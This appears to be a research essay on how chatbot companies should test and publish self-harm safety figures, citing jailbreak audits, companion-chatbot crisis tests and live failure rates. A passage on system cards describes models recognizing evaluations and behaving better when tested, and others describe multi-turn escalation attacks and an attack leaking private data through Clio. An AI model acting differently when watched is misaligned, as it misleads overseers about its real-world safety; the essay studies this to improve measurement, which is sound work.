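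To check the judge, ten clinicians graded 30 of the conversations, with three clinicians grading each. The judge matched the majority on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were that a criterion did not apply. On the 58 decisions where both the judge and the clinicians graded a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55 over all decisions, so some of the judge's apparent errors are points on which professionals differ. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was also one of the 18 chatbots, so it graded its own replies.

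### The bare model and the app

Mock and colleagues reached all 18 chatbots through an API, the interface developers use to connect their programs to a model. The app that the public uses can add a system prompt, filters and age checks. A spring 2026 audit at McGill University in Canada measured how much difference these additions make.

*Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) used an AI model as the attacker. The attacker opened with a harmless message and escalated over up to 20 turns toward one of ten harmful goals. The goals covered six of the seven kinds of harm in a Canadian online safety bill, leaving out CSAM because of its legal status. A judge rated how convincing and how specific each reply was, from 1 to 5. An attempt succeeded if the chatbot did not refuse and scored at least 4 on both. Each goal was tried in English and French, up to three times each, which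 made 60 runs per system.

| Chatbot | Success through the API | Success in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

These are success rates for a determined user who knows how to get around a refusal, so they are little evidence of what happens when someone asks plainly. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model resisted 59 of 60 such attempts, which shows that providers can build models that withstand them.

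Researchers got many replies from GPT-5.3-chat through the API that ChatGPT's app did not give. The app's safeguards may have blocked such replies, but the app also ran different models, mostly the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the larger GPT-5.5. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the safeguards or the models caused the difference. OpenAI could find out by testing one model both through the API and in the app.

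Meta AI's 5% is also hard to interpret, because its filter stopped 87% of the runs, generally at the harmless opening message. A product that refuses harmless questions will do well on any test made up only of attacks, so the checklist includes the refusal rate on harmless requests.

Anthropic's model cards show how much a system prompt can affect a chatbot's safety. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged "some regressions" in replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and wrote that changes to the system prompt of claude.ai, its own app, had largely fixed them. Other operators who build a chatbot on the same model don't automatically get that prompt. If Anthropic published only the claude.ai result, those operators would have no warning that they needed their own instructions. In the later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reported that the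 model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved its handling of them.

A test of the complete product can also miss the failure of one safeguard because another compensates for it. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio, an organization that works on biological risks, tested versions of OpenAI's model that had the same core but different safeguards. With all the safeguards of the public product, every version refused requests for help with evading screening. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request even without the classifiers. The equivalent for a chatbot that talks to suicidal users would be to report one failure rate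 for the model alone and another for the model with its filters.

### The same name, a different model

Google released a new Gemini Flash model during the Canadian audit, so Steel and colleagues repeated the API tests on it. Attempts to elicit harmful responses succeeded about as often overall, 58% of the time on the old model and 62% on the new one, but the rates for individual harms changed much more. Attempts involving self-harm fell from 10 successes in 12 runs to 4 in 12, while attempts to get help with bullying a child rose from 1 in 6 to 6 in 6. These samples are small, but an operator who switched models based on the overall rate would have made one problem better and another worse without knowing it.

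The change also affected the two languages differently. On the older model, attempts in English and French succeeded about equally often (57% and 60%). On the newer model, they succeeded 77% of the time in English and 47% in French.

A model's failure rate can change with its settings, even when the version stays the same. Mock and colleagues ran Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at two levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model works through a problem before it replies. Without the teen-aware prompt, the failure rate calculated from their published counts was 40% at minimal effort and 29% at extra-high effort. Higher effort costs the operator more, so users of a free app may not get the setting that the company used in its safety test.

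Companies sometimes also change a model without changing its name. Kaun (2026), of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the group found harmful content in 53% of GPT-5's responses to prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse, compared with 43% for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October 3, 2025 update that reduced undesired replies to users in distress by 65% to 80%. Both results can be right if the group tested GPT-5 before the update, but the name "GPT-5" doesn't identify which version it tested.

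### Companion chatbots in a crisis

A companion chatbot can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. In October 2026, researchers from Singapore's IMDA and the AI safety organization FAR.AI published a comparison of companion and general chatbots, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026). They used public interfaces to test Replika, three Character.AI characters (a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader"), Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

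An AI model played six people in crisis, from teenagers to an elderly widow, with speech and circumstances adapted to Singapore. It played each person at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, then with a plan that included a method, means or time. The test ran ten conversations of 20 turns for each combination of person, stage and product, or 960 conversations in total. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked them for nine harmful behaviors, including giving methods, endorsing harmful beliefs and taking the place of professional care.

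Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behavior in 46.7% of conversations and GPT-5.5 in 48.3%. They showed five or more in 10.0% and 16.7%, compared with 35.8% for Gemini, 76.7% for Replika, 82.5% for Grok and 85% to 92.5% for the three Character.AI characters. Liao and colleagues regard the isolated flags on Claude and GPT-5.5 as occasional misjudgments rather than a sustained pattern. That seems fair for ranking products, but a single reply that supplies a method could cause a death. A report should give a separate count of the most serious behaviors, whatever threshold it uses for the rest.

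The results also depended on which cases were tested. When the user moved from thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of conversations with five or more harmful behaviors fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful behaviors per conversation tripled, from 6 to 18. A test that included only users without a plan would have made Grok and Replika look much safer than they were with the users in greatest danger. Some of the difference may come from the judge reacting more strongly to explicit language.

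Recognizing the crisis would not have worked as the pass standard either, because Grok recognized the risk adequately in 85% of conversations and still showed five or more harmful behaviors in 82.5%.

The grading is the weakest part of the study. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviors but did not check the labels that GPT-5.4 gave to actual conversations. Two of them disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behavior that increased most among companion chatbots at the planning stage, and the researchers then revised that definition. GPT-5.4 also comes from the same company as GPT-5.5, one of the products it graded. Steel and colleagues avoided this problem by using judges from a company whose products they weren't testing. A gap as wide as 10% against 90% would probably remain with a different judge, but the gap between Claude and GPT-5.5 might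 not.

### How many tests are enough

A model can pass every safety test even if its true failure rate is above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a company runs 300 test conversations with suicidal users. A model that gives a harmful reply in 1% of such conversations would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of giving none in the test.

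By a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three, a chatbot that passes n tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 300 tests the limit is 1%, which would mean up to 10,000 bad replies in a million such conversations. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. Few companies could pay people to hold and grade that many conversations, but AI models can do both.

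The same caution applies when a test finds a few failures. The Canadian audit's 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from one successful attempt out of 60, and the standard 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 9%. For Gemini's 62%, the interval runs from roughly 49% to 74%. Claude was plainly more resistant than Gemini, but 60 attempts are too few to establish whether Claude's true rate is nearer 1% or 5%.

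These calculations assume independent tests that resemble real conversations. Three hundred runs could be 300 scenarios tried once or three scenarios tried 100 times, and the second design would provide very little evidence about a fourth scenario. Trying each scenario only once can also mislead, because the result may change on another attempt. In 27% of cases in the Canadian audit, repeated attempts at the same goal, in the same language and on the same system, differed in whether they succeeded. For Gemini the figure was 50%. The attacker reworded its messages each time, so some of this variation came from the attacker and not from the chatbot. A company should publish the number of scenarios and the number of times it tried each one.

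Transparency reports should also disclose discarded test conversations. Mock and colleagues could not score 208 attempts because the reply was blocked, empty, cut off or otherwise failed, and 98 of these came from one model, Qwen 3.8 Max. A safeguard may have blocked some of these replies. Excluding those could make a model look less safe than it is, while counting every technical error as a safe reply would make it look safer.

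### What the system cards contain

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish a lot about their safety tests in their system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has sections on challenging prompts, replies to users under 18, multi-turn attempts to defeat the safeguards, and mental-health conversations with simulated users who pressure the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also covers these subjects. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed several models' scores side by side for each category of harm. Anthropic divides its tests into harmful requests, child safety, mental health, and bias and integrity.

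| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | A category score, plus separate mental-health tests with simulated users | A section on suicide and self-harm and another on disordered eating |
| Child safety | A category score for sexual content involving minors, plus tests of replies to users under 18 | A section on child safety |
| Violence | A category score for extremism, plus a comparison of how models handle requests for help with planning attacks | General tests of harmful requests, with no separate section |
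| Harmless requests | A comparison of unnecessary refusals | A refusal rate |

The cards include unflattering results, such as the regressions on self-harm that Anthropic reported, so they are more than advertising. Anthropic also noted that Claude Opus 5's answers were too long and too detailed in some conversations about reducing the harm of a risky activity.

Google discloses less about its safeguards. It has released a content classifier, ShieldGemma, for outside developers, but Steel and colleagues found in June 2026 that Google did not disclose whether ShieldGemma also screens conversations with Gemini, or for which harms. Meta did not disclose this about its own classifier, Llama Guard, either. Anthropic had said that it runs its classifiers on its public product and had published their effect on refusals of ordinary requests. All four companies in the audit published a model card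 or usage policy, but none published incident data for its consumer chatbot or error rates for the systems that guess a user's age. They also generally did not let outsiders examine the safeguards on the finished app.

The companies' figures can't be compared with one another. OpenAI's self-harm scores in the August update range from 0.844 to 0.937 across models, where 1 is best. Anthropic's scores on clear-risk requests range from 98.6% to 99.3% for its 4.5 models. Each company writes its own test cases and sets its own standard, so the gap doesn't show that Claude fails far less often. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used challenging requests from real use and from people trying to break the model, while Anthropic generated its self-harm prompts artificially.

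A transparency report could reprint these results with the missing details and add results from the same tests on the model the app is running at the time. It could also include a change log like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Objections to publishing test scores

Once a test is public, developers can train on it. A model may learn to handle those prompts without becoming safer with users who word things differently. This is a good reason to keep the exact test cases private, but not to withhold the results or method. Mock and colleagues publish their criteria and prompts but withhold the full scenarios, partly because some involve requests for suicide methods. Liao and colleagues limit access to their conversations to verified researchers. A company could also write new cases for every report and keep some old ones for comparison. If the model failed 1% of the old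 cases and 8% of the new ones, readers would have good reason to suspect that it had learned the old ones. Simulated users also help because they write different messages each time.

Companies may also fear that a difficult test will make them look worse than a competitor with an easy one. For example, two companies might have identical chatbots that fail 1% of ordinary cases and 20% of hard ones. If the first company tests 900 ordinary cases and 100 hard ones, it reports a failure rate of 2.9%. If the second tests 100 ordinary cases and 900 hard ones, it reports 18.1% and looks worse, even though it has learned more about its chatbot's weaknesses. If both published the two rates separately, both would report 1% and 20%, though some newspapers would still quote only the higher number. Separate rates are only comparable if the companies agree on what counts as hard, so a shared set of cases,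 run by an outside tester on every chatbot, is a better basis for comparison. Each company could still publish its own harder tests to show whether its new model improves on the old one.

A harder problem is that models may detect that they are being tested and behave better than they would with a real user. The GPT-6 Astra card has a section on what OpenAI calls metagaming, which includes a model reasoning about how it will be graded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning about its alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deceiving users. It wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to take the findings on test awareness into account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the next major release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing that it was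 being evaluated.

That evidence does not come from tests with suicidal users, and a model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion. Many models write out their reasoning before they reply, so a company can check. Mock and colleagues had an AI model read the saved reasoning of nine chatbots to find out whether they had noticed a risk. A company could use the same method to find the conversations in which its model mentions a test, then compare failure rates. Suppose the model mentions a test in 200 of 1,000 conversations and fails in 1% of those, but fails in 4% of the other 800. The overall failure rate is 3.4%, but the 4% is probably the better guide to real use. This method misses cases where the model suspects a test without writing it down. It also can't prove that the suspicion caused the better behavior, since the conversations that look most artificial may be easier.

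Testers can also make the conversations more realistic, for instance by starting from real ones with the personal details removed. The company can then compare the test results with the failure rate in live use. If a chatbot fails 1% of test conversations but 3% of similar real ones, the 1% figure is unreliable, perhaps because the test cases are too easy or the model recognizes them as tests.

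## Failure rates in real conversations

To find out whether its tests resemble real use, a company also has to measure how often its chatbot fails in real conversations. Testers write every conversation in a self-harm test to involve a user at risk. In real use, the company first has to find such conversations among millions on other topics, and it doesn't know how many involve a user at risk.

### Four quantities

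A sentence such as "harmful conversations about suicide are very rare" could refer to the prevalence of suicidal thinking among users, the share of cases that the classifier detects, the chatbot's failure rate, or how often someone gets hurt afterward. Each can change while the others stay the same. If a company improves its classifier, it will count more suicidal users even if the actual number hasn't changed. A user may also ignore a dangerous reply, or die after a conversation that the chatbot handled well.

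### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

The percentage also depends on what the company counts. A chatbot might have 100,000 users who hold 500,000 conversations in a week, with 20 messages in each. If 150 of those users write about suicide that week, in 300 conversations and 3,000 messages, the company could report a prevalence of 0.15% of users, 0.06% of conversations or 0.03% of messages.

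The length of the period especially affects the percentage of users. If the same 150 of 100,000 users write about suicide every week, they are still 0.15% of users after four weeks. If 150 different users do so each week, the share over four weeks is 0.6%.

Message counts give heavy users far more weight than occasional users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. A message count would give the average person in this group as much weight as thousands of users who asked one question. Conversation counts have the same problem to a lesser degree. When Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users,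 about 639,000 remained.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

The best-known figures on distressed users come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which accompanied the October update to GPT-5.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
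| Test replies that met OpenAI's standard, before and after the update | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |
| Estimated fall in substandard replies in live use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The Australian Psychological Society converted the first user share into 560,000 people a week and the second into 1.2 million. Readers can't add up the categories, because one person may appear in several. They also can't directly compare the two prevalence figures for suicide, because the user share covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the message share also includes implicit signs of suicidal thinking.

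The test scores come from more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area, so the 91% doesn't mean that 9% of suicidal users got a bad reply. OpenAI warned in its system card addendum that the error rates in such tests "are not representative of average production traffic". For live use, it published only the relative improvement. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and in the first case ten times as many users would still get bad replies.

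The improvements also have different baselines. OpenAI compared live replies with those of the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

In a footnote, OpenAI explains why its prevalence figures are uncertain. It has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the true cases, and it compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick, along with 9,999 who are healthy. OpenAI did not give the precision or recall of its classifiers, so readers can't tell how many false alarms the 0.15% includes, how many cases it leaves out, or whether OpenAI corrected for either.

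### Disagreement among clinicians

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. With that much disagreement, a failure rate can depend heavily on how split votes are counted. For example, if two clinicians grade 100 replies and both call 10 bad, both call 64 acceptable, and disagree about the other 26, they agree 74% of the time. The failure rate is 10% if both must call a reply bad for it to count as a failure, and 36% if only one must.

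Raw agreement can also overstate how reliable the graders are, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. If each clinician approves half of the replies, chance agreement is 50%, and 74% agreement becomes 0.48 once corrected for chance. If each approves 80%, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 74% becomes 0.19. OpenAI called the reliability "fair" but did not publish a figure corrected for chance. Moore and colleagues published corrected figures for their labels of what users and chatbots wrote, which were 0.61 among the researchers and 0.57 between the researchers and the AI model that labeled most of the messages.

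A company should publish the corrected figure and the rule it uses when graders disagree. It should not rely on a single AI grader, whose ratings will look consistent even where professionals disagree.

### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new percentages for how many showed signs of crisis. If October's figure of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But both the users and the measurement method may have changed since then.

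OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with danger that becomes clear only over time. A user may hint at suicide in one conversation and ask an apparently harmless question in another. OpenAI now has a model write "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use for a limited time. Even a whole conversation can therefore be too small a unit for a transparency report, because a reviewer who reads only the second conversation would approve a reply that was dangerous for that user.

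The May post reports these gains in safe replies on difficult internal tests:

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Again, the post gives no baselines. If a 50% improvement is relative, the share of safe replies could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%. The post also doesn't report prevalence or failure rates in live use.

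OpenAI did publish failure rates from real conversations two months later, in the research paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, then had an AI model grade the last reply in each conversation. The figures are for the "Thinking" versions of four models.

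| Bad replies per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |

The rate of sexual content involving minors rose fivefold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, far too much to be chance. The rate of replies that encouraged emotional reliance also rose, from about 13 to 32 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The fall in unsafe self-harm replies, from 5.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 3.7 for GPT-5.4, is less certain. In the GPT-5.4 sample of about 700,000, that rate amounts to only about 26 replies, and its 95% interval of about 2.4 to 5.4 includes the GPT-5.2 rate.

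These rates are calculated over all replies, including those about cooking. If people used ChatGPT for twice as much coding and everything else stayed the same, the self-harm rate would fall although suicidal users were no safer. OpenAI could use its own sample to calculate the percentage of relevant replies that are unsafe, but outsiders can't reliably estimate it from the October figures. Dividing 5.6 unsafe replies per 100,000 by 50 messages per 100,000 with signs of suicidal thinking gives about 11%, but the two figures cover different models and groups of users. The October standard was also full compliance with desired behavior, which is stricter than not giving unsafe help.

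The sample also leaves out some of the conversations that matter most. Williams and colleagues used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which some users may choose for subjects they don't want saved.

For the typical category of bad reply, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt during the period may explain some of this variation. A company that measured only one week per half-year could report an improvement that disappeared a week later, so it should sample throughout the half-year.

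### Predicting the live rate

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) mainly tested a way of predicting these rates before release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed its last reply, had the new model write another, and graded the new replies. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a prediction of 10 would typically go with a true rate of about 7 or 15.

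OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts poorly predicted changes in live use. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate nearly halved. Among 13 cases where a live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the usual tests predicted the right direction in 7, and replaying real conversations did so in 12. Replaying conversations also largely avoids the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with almost all of the usual test cases.

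OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and in the worst case for GPT-5.4 the live rate was 21 times the prediction. Still, a company could publish its prediction at release and the live rate six months later. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 5.5 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 and found 3.7. For sexual content involving minors, they predicted 7.9 and found 12.3. They finalized these predictions after the release but before looking at the live results.

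### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's published scores on suicide and self-harm come from tests, so they don't show how often conversations on Claude.ai go wrong. In multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. Anthropic also tested whether models can recover from a bad start by having them continue real conversations in which older models had sometimes replied badly. Users had shared these conversations through its feedback button. Opus 4.5 replied appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 73%, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1.

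Anthropic has measured other kinds of harm in live use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, then a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, in 0.076% of conversations, was a risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, which covers a narrower group and counts users rather than conversations.

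The study is a better model for a transparency report than either company's regular pages. It gives the dates, the sample size and the rating instructions, with 95% intervals for the main rates. It also reports that the first screening kept almost 90% of the conversations that showed a moderate or severe problem or risk factor. Readers can use that figure to roughly correct an uncorrected rate of 0.076% to about 0.084%, if the screening missed severe cases as often as moderate ones. The check on the larger model is less convincing because it found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, and on a four-level scale a moderate case rated severe would meet that standard.

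The rates varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of use. A company can therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers. An Anthropic study of personal guidance also found that rates differed by subject. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), Claude flattered the user or gave in too readily in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

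### Whether anyone was hurt

A company's logs provide only indirect evidence of injury. Sharma and colleagues looked for users who wrote that they had acted on a false belief, or that they regretted sending a message Claude had drafted. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that a user had adopted a distorted view of reality, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something often don't return to the chatbot to say so, and some never realize what happened.

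Moore and colleagues studied chat logs from 19 people who had already come to harm. The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Moore and colleagues also cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role.

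These studies establish that serious harm happens, and the logs show what the chatbot wrote beforehand. The studies can't establish how often it happens, because the researchers chose people who reported harm. They also don't prove that the chatbot caused it. Measuring injuries would require information from outside the chat, such as medical records or follow-up surveys. Until a company has that information, its report should describe its figures as rates of bad replies and state that the number of injuries is unknown.

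### Estimating what the classifier missed

This invented example shows how a company can correct for the cases its classifier misses in 10 million conversations. A "true case" is a conversation in which the user is at risk of suicide.

1. The classifier flags 20,000 conversations. Reviewers read a random sample of these and find that 60% are true cases. The precision is therefore 60%, and there are about 12,000 true cases among the flags.
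2. The other 9,980,000 conversations have no flag. Reviewers examine a random 100,000 of them and find 20 true cases, or 0.02%. That implies about 2,000 missed cases in all.
3. The total is about 14,000 true cases, of which the classifier caught 12,000. Its recall is about 86%.
4. Reviewers grade the chatbot's replies. It failed in 5% of the true cases that the classifier caught and in 45% of those it missed.

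| | Conversations | True cases | True cases with a bad reply | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 12,000 | 600 | 5% |
| Not flagged | 9,980,000 | about 2,000 | about 900 | 45% |
| All | 10,000,000 | about 14,000 | about 1,500 | about 10.7% |

A report that covered only flagged conversations would give a failure rate of 5%, less than half the true rate, because most of the bad replies are in the one in seven cases that the classifier missed.

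The 45% is invented, but there is good reason to expect a gap, because the chatbot may also miss hints that are too subtle for the classifier. In the Stanford test with simulated teenagers, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases.

A company that reports only on flagged cases can also seem to improve by making its classifier worse. Suppose it adjusts the classifier to catch only the 8,000 most obvious cases, and the chatbot fails in 3% of those. The published failure rate falls from 5% to 3%, but 1,500 users still get a bad reply, and the classifier now misses 1,260 of them.

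The estimates depend on very few conversations. With 20 true cases in the unflagged sample, the 95% interval is about 12 to 31, which corresponds to 1,200 to 3,100 missed cases and a recall of roughly 80% to 91%. The failure rate is even less certain, because the 45% comes from nine bad replies out of 20. Even if the figures for flagged conversations were exact, the overall failure rate could be from about 7% to 15%.

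A company can narrow that range without reading many more conversations. Suppose a second, more sensitive model picks out the 100,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations, and these include 1,800 of the 2,000 missed cases. A random sample of 5,000 of those conversations would contain about 90 true cases, compared with the 20 found in the original sample of 100,000. The company still needs a random sample of the remaining 9.88 million conversations to check for cases the second model missed, and it has to weight the results from each group by the group's size.

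Recall can also be much lower for some kinds of conversation than for others. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a larger model's judgments. The classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme sex and violence, but only 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit material, and mistakenly flagged résumé advice and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers are now two years old, but differences like these are why one recall figure for a whole service isn't enough.

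### What to publish with a failure rate

To let readers interpret a live failure rate, a company has to publish:

- how it drew the sample, from which dates, and which conversations it left out
- the denominator, with separate rates for all conversations and for those that involve the harm
- the precision and recall of the classifier, and how it measured them
- a 95% interval for each estimate, and the number of cases behind it
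- the results by age group, language and model version
- any change to the definitions, the graders or the classifier since the last report

Breakdowns by age and language matter because an average can hide a group in much greater danger. If teenagers account for 10% of conversations about suicide, and the chatbot fails in 35% of theirs and 8% of everyone else's, the overall failure rate is 10.7%. Similarly, a classifier may recognize suicidal intent in English but miss the equivalent slang in Spanish.

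But a company can divide a small sample only so far. Three age groups, five languages and three model versions make 45 combinations, so the 20 missed cases in the example would leave most combinations with one case or none. The company would do better to publish separate breakdowns by age, language and model version, and to take extra samples from small groups such as younger teenagers. If a figure is still very uncertain, the company should publish the wide interval.

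Companies will almost inevitably change their definitions. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that its estimates "may change materially" as its definitions and methods developed, and that future measurements might not be comparable. The warning is reasonable, but a company could use one like it to explain away any bad result. As with Meta's switch to AI measurement, readers need figures for the same period under both the old and new definitions. OpenAI has done something similar in its research. Its graders had changed since GPT-5's system card, so Williams and colleagues recalculated that model's test results before comparing them with those of later models. They also disclosed an error in a live rate for fabricated facts, which they had registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of the correct 267.7.

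### Reading chats that nobody flagged

Measuring recall raises a privacy objection, because someone or something has to examine conversations the classifier didn't flag. Almost all of these involve people who are neither dangerous nor in danger. In the example, 99,980 of the 100,000 unflagged conversations are irrelevant. The work is also hard on the people who do it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe moderation as often traumatic and underpaid.

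AI models can do most of the reading, and Anthropic built Clio to do this. One model describes each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar descriptions, and a second model summarizes each group. Analysts see only the groups, and the system discards groups that are too small. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of analyzing 100,000 conversations at $48.81. They also checked a run of 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final summaries.

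These protections can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio and invented medical chats, that an outsider who plants conversations in the system can sometimes make its summaries reveal another user's private details. A transparency report needs much less detail than a written summary. The company can have a model answer fixed questions about each conversation, such as whether the user seemed suicidal and whether the reply met the standard, and publish only the totals. These totals would also include rare cases that Clio would discard along with its smallest groups.

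Accuracy is the more serious difficulty. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations each through the same tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Imperial College London audited the privacy protections. The researchers wrote their own questions but never saw a raw conversation. Some questions that had worked well on a public set of chats produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that "because no one can read the underlying conversations, these errors are hard to catch."

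When a harm is rare, even a tiny error rate in the grader can badly distort the estimate. Suppose an AI grader examines the 100,000 unflagged conversations, finds all 20 true cases, and wrongly labels just 0.02% of the harmless ones as suicidal. That adds 20 false cases. The company would then estimate about 4,000 missed cases instead of the true 2,000, and a recall of 75% instead of 86%. Reviewers can correct this by reading the 40 conversations the grader picked out. This intrudes on users' privacy much less than reading all 100,000, and software can remove names and other identifying details first.

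Checking those 40 won't reveal true cases that the grader missed. To measure those misses, the company needs conversations with known correct labels, which it can get by asking users for permission to have clinicians label theirs. But users who agree to share a conversation about suicide may write more openly than other users, which would make the grader seem better at detecting danger than it is. The company should therefore add test conversations with only indirect signs of risk and publish the grader's recall on those separately.

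## Self-harm: reporting what the chatbot and the company did

A failure rate shows how often the chatbot's replies to users who write about suicide broke the company's standard. Readers also need to know what the chatbot did for the user and whether anyone at the company stepped in. From July 2027, California will collect and post one figure on this, the number of times each operator referred a user to a crisis service.

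### The possible responses

A chatbot or its operator can respond to suicidal thoughts in at least seven ways, and the same user may get several of them.

| Response | What happens | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | The chatbot acknowledges the distress and keeps talking, without encouraging self-harm | Share of at-risk conversations in which the reply met the standard |
| Question about safety | The chatbot asks directly whether the user is thinking of suicide or is in danger now | Share of at-risk conversations with such a question |
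| Crisis referral | A notice or reply directs the user to a hotline, text line or similar service | Users who received one, how many of them were at risk, and how many opened the link |
| Pause | The operator stops the chatbot from replying for a time | Number and length of pauses, and how many users came back |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | The operator notifies someone whose details are linked to the account | Alerts, the delay before each one, and how many were mistaken |
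| Human review | Staff read the conversation and decide what to do | Cases opened, waiting times and decisions |
| Emergency contact | The operator asks police or an ambulance service to check on the user | Contacts, and the result where the operator knows it |

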